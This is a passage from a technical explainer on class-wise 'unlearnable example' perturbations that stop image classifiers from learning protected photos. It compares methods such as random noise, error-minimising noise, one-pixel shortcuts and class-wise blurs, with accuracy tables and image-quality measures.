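A linear classifier assigns a fixed weight to each pixel position, which doesn't help it recognise autoregressive noise. The noise's starting values are as likely to be positive as negative, and flipping their sign flips the whole pattern, so weights that raise a class's score for one draw lower it for the mirrored draw. In their 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear classifier fitted autoregressive noise with only 39.58% accuracy, compared with 53.88% for clean images. It fitted each of the ten other kinds of perturbation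 they tested with at least 99.9% accuracy. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on images with autoregressive noise scored only 13.77% on clean test images.

A network with the right filters can still classify the noise easily. Moving x_t to the other side of the equation shows that a filter with the weights β₁ to β₈ and −1 gives exactly zero everywhere on noise from its own class. Convolutional networks compute filters of this kind. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the weights of a three-layer network by hand, and it classified the noise perfectly without any training.

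Linear separability is therefore not necessary, and the failure of Yu and colleagues' version without patches shows that it isn't always sufficient either. The successful patterns are all easy for the network being trained to fit. This condition is looser than linear separability and harder to check in advance, because it depends on the architecture and the augmentation as well as the pattern.

### What remains inside a disrupted network

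When test accuracy is low, the network may have no useful information about objects, or it may have some that its last layer doesn't use. To distinguish these cases, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 after every epoch of training on marked images. For each saved network, they replaced the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores, and trained the new one on 5,000 clean images while keeping the other layers frozen. As a baseline, they did the same with an untrained network with random weights. The table gives the final accuracy after ordinary training and the best accuracy from any saved epoch with a new last layer.

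| Pattern in the training images | Clean accuracy after ordinary training | Best clean accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Class-wise random noise | 10.03% | 66.79% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.77% | 58.73% |
| Class-wise tinted squares | 10.32% | 48.09% |
| One recoloured pixel per class | 15.35% | 47.70% |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 14.49% | 34.09% |
| None (random weights) | – | 35.97% |

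All five patterns reduce a network's accuracy to near chance, but the features it learns differ greatly between them. Features learned with error-minimising noise were slightly worse than random features, while those learned with random noise were good enough to classify two thirds of the test images correctly.

The 66.79% for random noise comes from early epochs. It nearly matches the 66.58% that the ResNet-18 in the 2022 experiment reached with its original last layer before its accuracy fell. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report that later epochs corrupted the early features, so the finished network is much less useful than 66.79% suggests. With the tinted squares, the network in the 2022 experiment never scored above 24.51%, but a new last layer gets 48.09%, so the features contained information about the objects that the original last layer did not use.

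The results also vary with architecture. For class-wise error-minimising noise, the new last layer did worse than the random baseline in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, two convolutional networks. It did better than the baseline in a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another (44.90% against 37.40%).

Retraining the last layer is a poor way to build a network. Yu and colleagues got 82.6% accuracy from a ResNet-18 trained only on the clean tenth of CIFAR-10, which is also 5,000 images. But retraining the last layer is useful for inspecting a network, which matters to a publisher who wants to keep information out of a model. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey *SoK* that a model with poor accuracy on clean data may need only a small change in its weights to do well, so accuracy alone can overstate the protection.

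### Does the pattern make the network more linear?

Two papers from 2026 propose explanations that also cover autoregressive noise. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu and colleagues argue that all these perturbations make a deep network behave more like a linear model, which limits its ability to represent objects.

They measured linearity indirectly, by how much damage an attack did to a trained network. An attacker with access to the network can calculate whether raising or lowering each brightness value of a test image would increase the loss, and then shift every value slightly in the direction that does. The calculation treats the network as linear near the image, so the attack should do more damage to a network that is close to linear.

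Liu and colleagues used each of eight methods to perturb half of the training images, and compared the resulting network with one trained only on clean images. When an attack shifted the test images by 1/255, the network trained on partly perturbed data lost between 9.6 and 25.4 percentage points more accuracy than the clean-trained one, depending on the perturbation method. The difference was 25.15 points for autoregressive noise. The linearisation account is the only one that predicts this vulnerability to tiny changes at test time.

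Although it was more linear by this measure, the network trained with Liu and colleagues' own perturbations on half of the images classified 89.73% of clean test images correctly, slightly more than the 87.69% of the network trained on clean images only. Greater linearity may therefore accompany the perturbations without causing the collapse. The measure is also ambiguous, since a network can be vulnerable to small shifts for other reasons, such as relying on faint details.

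Liu and colleagues offer a second observation that bears more directly on why the object goes unlearned. In their tests, the average gradient from perturbed images was nearly orthogonal to the average gradient from clean images. If a fraction α of the training set is perturbed, one small step of gradient descent then changes the loss on clean images by

−η (1 − α) ‖∇L_c‖²

where L_c is that loss and η the learning rate. When every image is perturbed, α is 1 and the change is zero, so training makes no progress on clean images at all. This can't hold throughout training for every pattern. With class-wise random noise, clean accuracy rose to 66.58% before it fell, so in the early epochs the gradients from marked images must have helped.

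### Does the pattern cut the link between clean and marked images?

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, start from the internal features that a trained network computes for an image with and without its perturbation. They ask how much one set of features reveals about the other, and measure it by mutual information:

I(Z; Z′) = E[ log ( p(z, z′) / (p(z) p(z′)) ) ]

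Z stands for the features of the clean image and Z′ for those of the perturbed one. The value is zero when Z and Z′ are independent. Zhu and colleagues argue that if the value is low, what the network learned about perturbed images won't carry over to clean ones.

On CIFAR-10, the estimated mutual information was 0.7122 for a network trained on clean images and 0.6400 for one trained on error-minimising noise. Perturbations designed to lower it further gave 0.4969 and a clean accuracy of 9.95%. Adding a mutual information term to error-minimising noise also lowered accuracy, from 24.17% to 15.62%. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers deliberately changed mutual information and accuracy fell.

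The methods' ranking by accuracy loss had a rank correlation of 0.7818 with mutual information and 0.0333 with the linear separability of the noise, where 1 is a perfect match. The mutual information figure includes harmless random noise as a tenth data point, while the separability figure covers only nine methods. On the same nine methods, the published numbers give 0.70 for mutual information. The gap remains large, but six of the nine methods have separability scores between 96% and 100%, so their order on that scale means little.

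A result from the paper's appendix is harder to reconcile with the theory. Error-minimising noise reduced mutual information by almost the same amount under ordinary training (0.0722) and adversarial training (0.0731), but accuracy fell by 70.28 points in the first case and only 0.53 points in the second. The theoretical argument doesn't rule this out, since it shows only that lower mutual information raises an upper bound on the error, not that the error itself must rise.

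This account's most distinctive prediction is that poisoning should harm deeper networks more. A linear classifier has no internal features, so its mutual information is that of the images themselves, and a small perturbation can't reduce it much. Deeper networks can amplify the perturbation from layer to layer. Zhu and colleagues found that error-minimising noise lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by only 7 percentage points, from 39.13% to 32.09%. They take this as evidence against a linear shortcut, which should harm a linear model most.

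The example with two weights suggests another reading, that the pattern harms a deep network more than a linear model. In a linear model, the pattern reduces the weight on the object without removing it, and even a small weight can determine the prediction on a clean image. A deep network also has to learn its object features, and the pattern takes away the gradients it needs to learn them.

Zhu and colleagues' results for autoregressive noise are a better test of what makes a pattern easy:

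| Network | Trained on clean images | On error-minimising noise | On autoregressive noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected layers | 56.15% | 32.50% | 56.75% |
| Three fully connected layers | 62.12% | 28.54% | 62.02% |
| LeNet-5 (small, convolutional) | 80.68% | 26.30% | 73.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 24.17% | 17.41% |

Fully connected layers have no sliding filters, and autoregressive noise did not harm them, as expected if the noise disrupts training only when the network can detect it. But LeNet-5 does have filters, and it lost only about 7 points. A convolutional network can detect the noise, as the hand-written one did, but a trained network evidently isn't guaranteed to learn the right filters before it learns to recognize the objects.

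## What other class-wise patterns have been built?

Most other class-wise patterns are fainter than the speckles, numerals and checkerboards of 2021. A publisher can spread a small change over the whole picture, concentrate it on one pixel, or blur each picture with a filter specific to its class. The usual test is again to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every training image marked.

### Random noise, drawn once per class

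The simplest of these patterns is random noise. For each class, the publisher draws one small random number per colour value and adds the same numbers to every picture in that class. Huang and colleagues drew the numbers uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues instead set each number to one of those two limits at random, which gave the 10.03% accuracy in their 2023 study.

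The noise works only because it correlates with the label. When Huang and colleagues sampled new noise for every image within the same limits, the network still learned the objects.

Huang and colleagues found that a trainer can get around class-wise random noise by stopping at about the 15th epoch, because the network learns a good deal about the objects before it starts to use the noise. They therefore looked for noise that would work throughout training.

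### Noise that minimises the loss

Huang and colleagues compute this noise with a source network, a ResNet-18 that the publisher trains only for this purpose. They choose the network's parameters θ and the class patterns δ by solving

min_θ E [ min_δ L(f_θ(x + δ_y), y) ], with every value of δ between −ε and ε

where f_θ is the source network, L is the loss, E is the average over the training images, and ε is 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Both minimisations lower the same loss, unlike in adversarial training, so the noise makes the marked images as easy as possible to classify. The formula has no term for clean test images, so poor accuracy on them is only an indirect result.

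For class-wise noise, the procedure on CIFAR-10 is:

1. Train the source network for ten steps on images that carry the current patterns.
2. Go through the images one by one. For each colour value, calculate whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, and move the class's pattern by 0.8/255 in that direction.
3. Cut back any value of the pattern that has passed 8/255 in either direction.
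4. Repeat until the source network misclassifies fewer than 10% of the marked images.

Huang and colleagues note that the source network must train for only a few steps at a time. Otherwise it would probably learn to classify the images by their objects, and the noise would have little loss left to remove. They computed the patterns from a fifth of the training images and added them to the whole training set. This took about 10% as long as an ordinary training run, compared with 60% for the sample-wise form.

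The patterns cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 16.42% and that of three other kinds of network to between 13% and 17%. On the first 100 classes of ImageNet, with ε doubled to 16/255, they cut accuracy from 76.52% to 2.70%, compared with 1% for random guessing.

A publisher can also compute the patterns from other people's pictures. Huang and colleagues made patterns from ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10, such as Siamese cats for cats and oxen for deer. Adding these patterns to CIFAR-10 reduced the accuracy of three networks to about 10%.

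Class-wise noise can disrupt training even when it covers only part of each image. Huang and colleagues computed a square of noise for each class and put it at a random place in each image. Accuracy was 19.19% with squares of 16 by 16 pixels and 87.23% with squares of 8 by 8 pixels.

Huang and colleagues also added one class's pattern to clean test images of other classes, a check that Evtimov and colleagues did not run. When at least 80% of the training images carried random or error-minimising noise, the network assigned about three quarters of these test images to the pattern's class.

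### Four blocks of colour

The four tinted squares that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested in 2022 are an example of what they call "Regions" noise, which divides the picture into equal blocks. For each block, the publisher tosses a coin for each of red, green and blue to decide whether to raise or lower that colour by 8/255 throughout the block. If red goes up, green down and blue up, a pixel with the values 120, 64 and 200 becomes 128, 56 and 208.

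The number of blocks makes a large difference:

| Blocks per image | Highest clean accuracy during training | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.83% | 74.79% |
| 2 | 34.96% | 31.14% |
| 4 | 24.51% | 11.45% |
| 16 | 24.54% | 20.32% |
| 64 | 33.21% | 13.00% |
| 128 | 44.26% | 12.22% |
| 1,024 (one per pixel) | 66.58% | 11.64% |

Four blocks gave the lowest accuracy in both columns. This pattern, set by a few coin tosses, also disrupted training more than class-wise error-minimising noise, which took a neural network to compute. In the same experiment, accuracy with that noise peaked at 33.22% and ended at 19.19%.

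Using two blocks may only partly fix the shortage of tints that weakens a single block. Two blocks allow 64 patterns, and if a publisher draws ten at random, the chance that all ten differ is only about 48%. Four blocks allow 4,096 patterns, which raises the chance to about 99%.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tried smooth colour waves, because networks seem to favour slowly varying patterns too. The waves worked less well, leaving networks with final accuracies between 29% and 49%.

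### Patches that vary around a class centre

Yu and colleagues' synthetic perturbations, which cut accuracy from 94.69% to 13.54%, also consist of square patches, but the patches differ from image to image. For a 32 by 32 picture, Yu and colleagues make them in five steps:

1. Lay out a grid of 5 by 5 patches, each 8 pixels wide. One number per patch makes 25 numbers, which together are a point in a 25-dimensional space.
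2. Assign each class a different corner of a hypercube, the counterpart of a cube in that space.
3. For each image, draw a random point near its class's corner. The way the 25 numbers vary together also differs from class to class.
4. Fill each patch with its number. The grid is 40 pixels wide, so crop it to 32 by 32.
5. Scale the result to a fixed L2 size and add it to the picture.

The perturbations are linearly separable as long as the sides of the hypercube are long enough compared with the scatter around its corners.

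The L2 limit for a CIFAR-10 image is √3072 × 6/255, or about 1.30. This is less than the 1.74 that a cap of 8/255 per value allows, although a single value may exceed 8/255. Yu and colleagues chose an L2 limit to preserve the variation within a class. Scaling to meet this limit keeps the proportions between the patches, whereas a cap on each value would flatten the largest ones.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the patches protect the perturbations against cropping because they give neighbouring pixels similar values, as in natural images. Cropping shifts a picture by a few pixels. After a two-pixel sideways shift, six of the eight columns in each patch keep the same values. If each pixel's value were chosen independently, the same shift would put an unrelated value at every position.

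Class-wise random noise also has no patches, yet it still works after cropping, probably because every image in a class gets the same noise. The network has to learn only ten noise fields, each at a limited number of shifts, while Yu and colleagues' method draws a new field for each of 50,000 images.

The method falls between the class-wise and sample-wise forms because all images of a class share a corner but no two share a pattern. Zhang and colleagues' survey *SoK* lists it as class-wise, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues count it as sample-wise. A trainer who obtained one original image would recover only that image's pattern and a rough idea of the class's corner.

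The perturbations also work on larger images. On the first 100 ImageNet classes, they lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.7% to 11.0%. On CIFAR-10, they were somewhat less effective against the older network VGG-11 than against ResNet-18, leaving VGG-11 with 28.3% accuracy.

### One recoloured pixel

Wu and colleagues' One-Pixel Shortcut recolours its one pixel as strongly as possible, with one position and one colour for each class.

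A program finds the position and colour by trying every candidate. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions, and Wu and colleagues allow eight colours, in which red, green and blue are each fully off or fully on. This gives 8,192 candidates per class. For a target colour c, the program measures how far the pixel's original colour in each image x is from it:

D(x) = |x_red − c_red| + |x_green − c_green| + |x_blue − c_blue|

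It then scores each candidate by dividing the mean of D over the class by the variance of D, and keeps the candidate with the highest score.

A high mean indicates a large change, and a low variance indicates that the change is about the same size in every picture. Suppose one position near the top of the ship pictures is nearly always bright sky. Painting it black might give a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 0.1, for a score of 24. A position in the middle might show a white hull in one picture and dark water in the next. Black would change the first a lot and the second very little, so the mean might be 1.5 and the variance 0.6, for a score of 2.5.

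The chosen pixels cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.01% to 15.56%. The accuracy of two small vision transformers fell from 87–89% to about 18%, and a ResNet-18's accuracy on the first 100 ImageNet classes fell from 76.18% to 9.68%. Using a larger network did not restore accuracy. Six versions of one architecture, with 0.37 million to 146 million parameters, scored between 14.74% and 21.75%, with no steady trend by size.

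Much of the effect comes from the search. When Wu and colleagues picked the position and colour at random for each class, accuracy averaged 50.67% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.29 points. When they searched for the position and colour using only 500 images, or 1% of the training set, accuracy was 32.87%.

Wu and colleagues also tested position and colour separately. With the chosen positions but random colours, accuracy was 46.22%. When each class had a fixed colour but the position varied from image to image, accuracy was 85.34%. Position therefore provides most of the signal, but the network learns the mark best when both are constant. Painting three pixels per image instead of one lowered accuracy further, to 9.74%.

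### A different blur for each class

*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023), short for "convolution-based unlearnable dataset", blurs every image in a class with the same filter, using a different filter for each class. It doesn't add a pattern to the images.

A 3 by 3 filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its eight neighbours. The publisher sets one randomly chosen weight to 1 and draws each of the others uniformly between 0 and a blur parameter p_b, which is 0.3 for CIFAR-10. After filtering, the publisher divides all pixel values by the largest one so that they lie between 0 and 1 again.

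Take a dark pixel just to the left of a light area, and one class's filter:

```
Brightness           Filter
0.2  0.2  0.8        0.1  0.0  0.2
0.2  0.2  0.8        0.3  1.0  0.1
0.2  0.2  0.8        0.0  0.2  0.1
```

Multiplying each brightness by the weight in the same place and adding the results gives 0.64 for the middle pixel, which lies at the edge. The weights add up to 2, so an evenly dark area becomes 0.4 and an evenly light one 1.6. If 1.6 is the largest value in the picture, dividing by it turns the light area into 1, the dark area into 0.25 and the middle pixel into 0.40. The edge is now softer, while the even areas keep their contrast.

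Another class's filter might have total weights of 0.7 in the left column, 1.2 in the middle and 0.1 on the right, which would turn the same pixel into 0.29. If the light area were on the left instead, this filter would give 0.51, while the first would still give 0.40. Each class's filter therefore smears edges differently, and a convolutional network can detect this difference anywhere in the picture.

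The blur is considerable because, with p_b at 0.3, the eight other weights add up to 1.2 on average, more than the main weight of 1. For ImageNet pictures, Sadasivan and colleagues used 9 by 9 filters with p_b at 0.06, where the other 80 weights add up to 2.4 on average. Raising p_b strengthens both the disruption and the blur.

A ResNet-18 trained on the filtered CIFAR-10 images classified 18.48% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.66% when trained on clean images. On the first 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 80.66% to 8.96%.

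Three further tests show that the network relies on the filters and that the blur itself does little harm:

- With a single filter for all ten classes, the network reached 90.47% on clean images, so the blurred pictures still contained most of what it needed.
- On test images that carried their own class's filter, the network trained on class-wise filters scored 99.91%.
- When the researchers gave each class's test images another class's filter, the score dropped to 2.53%, well below chance.

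Sadasivan and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified problem with two classes. The classes are round clouds of points, N(μ, I) and N(−μ, I), that differ only in position. Filtering multiplies the points by a matrix A_y that depends on the class y, so the clouds become N(yA_yμ, A_y²) and now differ in shape too. The best possible classifier for the filtered points uses both differences, but clean points don't have the difference in shape. Sadasivan and colleagues show that for any filter on one class (from a family with weights a, 1, a), there is a filter for the other that makes this classifier less accurate on clean points than the best classifier for clean data. The theorem doesn't guarantee that accuracy falls to chance, and it doesn't cover deep networks.

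They add that CUDA's changes are not linearly separable, but their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the changes for three classes. This is weaker evidence than fitting a linear classifier, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did for autoregressive noise.

Other groups have since built class-wise patterns for data other than photographs. Zhang and colleagues' survey lists PosCUDA (2024), which applies the blurring idea to speech recordings, and RegText (2025), which adds shortcuts to text.

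### What the patterns need, and whether the results repeat

All these methods need labels, but only error-minimising noise needs a surrogate network to stand in for the trainer's. Random noise, colour blocks and Yu and colleagues' patches don't depend on the pictures, so a publisher can make them before taking any photographs. The one-pixel method has to examine the pictures but doesn't use a network to do it.

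The table gives the computing time for CIFAR-10, the first published accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean images, and the accuracy in later experiments by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. The same group also produced the first accuracies for random noise and colour blocks, so its later results in those two rows are not independent checks.

| Pattern | Computing time | First accuracy | Later accuracy |
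|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise random noise | not reported | 11.64% | 10.03% |
| Four colour blocks | not reported | 11.45% | 10.32% |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | about 10% of a training run | 16.42% | 19.19%, 14.49% |
| Patches around a class centre | under 3 seconds | 13.54% | 25.75% |
| One recoloured pixel | about 30 seconds | 15.56% | 15.35% |
| Class-wise blur (CUDA) | 10.8 seconds | 18.48% | – |

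The simple methods are much faster than error-minimising noise, though reports of how long that noise takes to generate differ. Sadasivan and colleagues report 24 minutes for CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues about half an hour, and Yu and colleagues, who timed the sample-wise form, almost an hour.

The one-pixel result was almost identical in the later experiment, but accuracy with Yu and colleagues' patches was 12 points higher, under the same L2 limit. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may come from the training schedule or the random draws. Accuracy with sample-wise error-minimising noise varied more, from 19.93% in Huang and colleagues' paper to 24.56% and 32.83% in the later ones.

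All six patterns destroy most of a network's accuracy regardless of who runs the test, but a gap of a few points between two of them is weak evidence of which is stronger. The patches disrupt training slightly more than the single pixel in the first published figures, but the pixel is more disruptive by ten points in the later ones.

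## How much visible damage does disruption cost?

Random noise, tinted blocks and a single recoloured pixel each reduce a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 10% and 16%. The noise adds a fine grain to the picture, the blocks tint its quarters, and the pixel leaves a sharp dot on an otherwise untouched image. For a publisher who wants to know which of them spoils the picture least, the perturbation budget, the usual measure of fidelity, is a poor guide.

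### Equal sizes, different looks

The L2 norm puts all patterns for 32 by 32 colour images on one scale:

| Pattern | L2 size | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Patches around a class centre | 1.30 | 32.6 dB |
| One recoloured pixel | at most 1.73 | at least 30.1 dB |
| Every value changed by 8/255 | 1.74 | 30.1 dB |
| 22 values set to the maximum | about 2.7 | 26.2 dB |
| Squares of light and shade, γ = 0.9 | about 3.2 | 24.8 dB |

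The last two rows assume that brightness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A value raised to the maximum has a mean squared change of 1/3, so 22 such values give a size of √(22/3). For the light and shade, the calculation also assumes that exactly one square covers each value and changes it by 10%. The stronger setting of γ = 0.70, which Evtimov and colleagues recommended for countering augmentation, would triple the size to 9.6.

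The light-and-shade pattern has the largest size in the table, but a viewer could mistake it for uneven lighting. Nobody would mistake 22 coloured dots for part of the scene.

The last column gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which many papers report as a measure of image quality:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared change per value, with values scaled from 0 to 1. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. For images of one size, PSNR contains the same information as the L2 norm, so it has the same limitation. Unlike the L2 norm, PSNR corrects for the number of pixels. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 on a 224 by 224 image, but a PSNR of 30.1 dB on both.

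The limit on pixel changes gives a simple check on published PSNR figures. If no pixel value changes by more than 8/255, PSNR is at least about 30.1 dB, rising to about 36.1 dB for a limit of 4/255.

### Scores that take structure into account

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares the original and the marked picture in small windows. It uses the mean brightness μ and variance σ² of each version, and the covariance σ_xy between them:

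SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂))

The constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1, keep the result stable in flat areas. The picture's score is the average over all windows, and a score of 1 means the two versions are identical.

Raising every value by 8/255 in a patch of sky with a mean brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.02 gives an SSIM of 0.998. If each value randomly rises or falls by 8/255 instead, SSIM drops to about 0.63, although the L2 norm of the change is the same. The same random noise leaves SSIM at about 0.95 in a patch of fur with a standard deviation of 0.1. Grain is much easier to see in a clear sky than in fur, so SSIM is closer than the L2 norm to what a viewer notices. The MS-SSIM variant also compares shrunken copies of the picture, where fine grain averages out.

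LPIPS measures the distance between a neural network's internal features for the clean and poisoned versions of an image, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which distorted image looked closer to an original. A lower score means the versions are more similar. Because class-wise patterns exploit signals that networks pick up and people miss, LPIPS may overstate some of the visible damage they do.

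Two other scores don't use the original image. CLIP-IQA uses a model trained on pictures and captions to measure how well an image fits a phrase such as "good photo" compared with its opposite, and higher is better. BRISQUE checks whether local contrasts follow the statistics of natural photographs, and lower is better. Both measure quality, which is only part of fidelity, so a sharp photograph of the wrong dog would score well on both.

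### More blur, more disruption

CUDA, which blurs each class with its own filter, has no fixed limit on how much it changes an image. The amount depends on the edges in the image. Sadasivan and colleagues avoided small added noise because adversarial training is designed to cope with it, and they feared that larger noise would destroy the meaning of the images. A blur can change pixel values a great deal along edges and still leave the shapes recognisable.

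The publisher controls the damage with the blur parameter p_b. In an average 3 by 3 filter, the main weight makes up about 71% of the total at p_b = 0.1, 45% at 0.3 and 33% at 0.5.

Sadasivan and colleagues compared these three settings on CIFAR-10. More blur gave lower clean test accuracy and worse pictures, but even the weakest setting withstood ordinary training. (One sentence in the appendix has it the other way round, with 0.1 disrupting more. It contradicts the main text and the sentences just before it, so it is probably a slip.)

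They chose p_b = 0.3 because of a countermeasure they had designed. The trainer repeatedly searches for the class-wise filters that most raise the model's loss, applies them to the blurred images, and trains on the result. This restored accuracy to about 78% at p_b = 0.1, but to no more than 50% at the two higher settings. Of those two, 0.3 looked closer to the originals. The extra blur from 0.1 to 0.3 was therefore needed only to resist a determined trainer, and a publisher who expected only ordinary training could have used 0.1.

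Sadasivan and colleagues found that larger filters, such as the 9 by 9 filters used for ImageNet pictures, disrupt training more. Larger filters also smear each pixel over a wider area. In *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2026) say the resulting blur is often unacceptable for people who share photographs or artwork online.

### Undoing part of the blur

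Their alternative, Imperfect Restoration Poisoning (IRP), blurs the images and then removes some of the blur again. The method is older than the date suggests, since Zhang, Chen and colleagues list it as a paper from the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision. For each class, the publisher takes four steps:

1. Blur all the images of the class with a random CUDA filter R_c.
2. Cut the blurred images into patches of the same size as the filter, and pair each patch η with the original value y at its centre.
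3. Find the one set of weights α that best predicts the original values from the patches, by minimising the sum of (y − αᵀη)² over all patches of the class.
4. Arrange these weights as a second filter A_c and apply it to the blurred images.

A row of brightness values is enough to see why something remains. Suppose the blur adds half of the left neighbour to each value, so b_i = x_i + 0.5x_{i−1}. Subtracting half of the blurred left neighbour gives

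b_i − 0.5b_{i−1} = x_i − 0.25x_{i−2}

The ghost of the left neighbour has gone, and a fainter, negative ghost of the value two places away has replaced it. A class whose blur came from the right would end up with its ghost on the right. The network can learn this difference, although each picture is now much closer to the original. (The real method would choose slightly different weights, because it fits them to the pictures.)

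The second filter is too small for complete restoration. Two 9 by 9 filters in a row act like one 17 by 17 filter with 289 entries. A perfect restoration would need a 1 in the middle and 0 in the other 288 places, but the publisher has only 81 weights to adjust. Huang, Styborski and colleagues prove that perfect restoration is impossible under a mild condition on the blur.

They compared the two methods on the first 100 ImageNet classes:

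| Measure | Unmodified | CUDA | IRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM (higher is better) | – | 0.561 | 0.775 |
| MS-SSIM (higher is better) | – | 0.831 | 0.903 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | – | 0.272 | 0.142 |
| CLIP-IQA (higher is better) | 0.787 | 0.528 | 0.706 |
| BRISQUE (lower is better) | 16.625 | 29.570 | 17.318 |
| Clean test accuracy, ResNet-18 | 77.66% | 6.10% | 1.98% |

IRP scores better than CUDA on all five image measures and also disrupts training more. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy to 10.39%, compared with 21.89% for CUDA. So a given amount of disruption doesn't always require the same amount of visible damage. CUDA kept an advantage against one countermeasure, which combines greyscale conversion with heavy compression.

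Some of the gain in SSIM may come from undoing a shift in the picture rather than from reducing blur. The main weight of a CUDA filter sits at a random position, so the filter also shifts the picture, by up to four pixels with a 9 by 9 filter. Viewers wouldn't notice the shift, but it lowers SSIM, which compares matching positions. If the second filter moves the picture back, SSIM rises even if the picture gets no sharper. However, CLIP-IQA and BRISQUE don't depend on alignment, and IRP scores much closer to the unmodified pictures on both.

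The combined filter is larger than CUDA's, which alone might explain the stronger disruption. To check, Huang, Styborski and colleagues followed the CUDA filter with either a second random blur or a random sharpening filter. Neither version matched IRP, and both produced worse pictures. The fitted restoration therefore seems to matter more than the filter size. However, the publisher must fit the second filter to the original images, while CUDA's filters are generated from random numbers alone.

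The paper measures image quality only for CUDA and IRP. It tests how much seven other methods disrupt training but gives no quality scores for them, so a publisher can't use it to judge whether IRP pictures look better than pictures with faint noise.

### Do larger pictures need stronger patterns?

CUDA's history suggests a general rule that tiny changes are enough to disrupt ordinary training, and visible changes are needed only to survive countermeasures or to mark larger pictures. The CIFAR-10 results fit the first part well, since patterns with an L2 size between 1.3 and 1.75 bring accuracy close to chance. The part about larger pictures is doubtful.

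The best evidence for a link between disruption and visible damage comes from two patterns that Huang, Styborski and colleagues had to strengthen for ImageNet pictures, because the original settings did not disrupt training enough. They let Yu and colleagues' patches change each pixel value by up to 16/255, and they recoloured five pixels instead of one. Accuracy was then 6.62% with the patches but still 51.00% with the five pixels.

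Yet both patterns had brought accuracy down to about 10% on the same 100 classes in their inventors' own tests, so the image size was hardly the problem. Huang, Styborski and colleagues attribute the weakness of the pixels to their augmentation, which randomly crops each picture and resizes the crop. A single pixel can fall outside the crop, and if it doesn't, resizing blends it with its neighbours. They chose this augmentation because it is common in ImageNet training and makes every defence more effective.

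Larger images should even help the publisher when the pattern covers the whole picture. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so a network can add up 49 times as many weak cues about the label.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Unlearnable Examples*, provide the clearest evidence. They added computed class-wise patterns to the same 100 ImageNet classes at three limits and trained five kinds of network:

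| Limit per value | ResNet-18 accuracy | Average of five networks | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 71.39% | 72.78% | – |
| 4/255 | 8.96% | 6.76% | 41.25 dB |
| 8/255 | 5.46% | 3.77% | 35.54 dB |
| 16/255 | 2.03% | 1.60% | 30.74 dB |

At a PSNR of 41.25 dB, pixel values typically change by about 2 steps on the 255-step scale. This removes 66 of the 73 percentage points of average accuracy, and quadrupling the limit on pixel changes removes only five more. There is a trade-off, but most of the disruption requires very little visible damage.

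In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues trained an earlier method for erasable protection, which damaged the images heavily but disrupted training less. Its pictures had a PSNR of 9.23 dB, a typical change of roughly 88 steps, and the five networks still averaged 42.35%. With a visible badge on each picture, they averaged 58.18%. A strong change does little to disrupt training unless it is tied to the label in a form that the network can easily learn.

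The part of the rule about countermeasures holds up better, although a pattern prepared for the right countermeasure can gain some resistance without becoming more visible. For a fixed design such as CUDA, more resistance did require more blur. But Wang and colleagues improved resistance to JPEG compression while staying within the same limit of 4/255. On CIFAR-10, compressing the images brought average accuracy back to 63.53% when they had ignored compression while computing the patterns, but only to 39.12% when they had simulated it.

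### Patterns that an authorised user can remove

Wang and colleagues also wanted authorised users to be able to remove the damage. The owner can publish marked images and send the patterns privately to these users, who subtract them before training. Class-wise patterns suit this purpose because a user has to store only one pattern per class, along with the labels.

The recovered image differs slightly from the original because it contains a hidden identifying message, which lets the owner still prove ownership if someone removes the pattern and leaks the result. Wang and colleagues embed the message first, then train a network on the images and repeatedly adjust a perturbation for each image. At the end of each round, they average the perturbations within each class to get the pattern its images share.

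They derive the adjustment from mutual information, arguing that a network learns nothing useful if its output is independent of the picture. But they actually minimise the average uncertainty of the network's individual predictions, which favours patterns that make the network confident. This is close to the error-minimising noise of Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), except that the formula for adjusting the patterns doesn't contain the labels.

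A ResNet-18 scored 10.50% on CIFAR-10 with the patterns in place at 4/255. It scored 94.43% after the patterns were removed, compared with 94.49% for the original images. On the 100 ImageNet classes, it scored 69.72% after removal, compared with 71.39% for the original images. Wang and colleagues attribute the small remaining loss to the hidden message.

The claim that the patterns are exactly reversible holds only if nothing else alters the file. If a pixel value of 253 rises by 4, it is capped at 255, and subtracting 4 then gives 251 instead of 253. Lossy compression also adds errors. These errors hardly matter for training when the patterns are this small. They would matter more if an owner released a visibly damaged public version and relied on authorised users to restore it.

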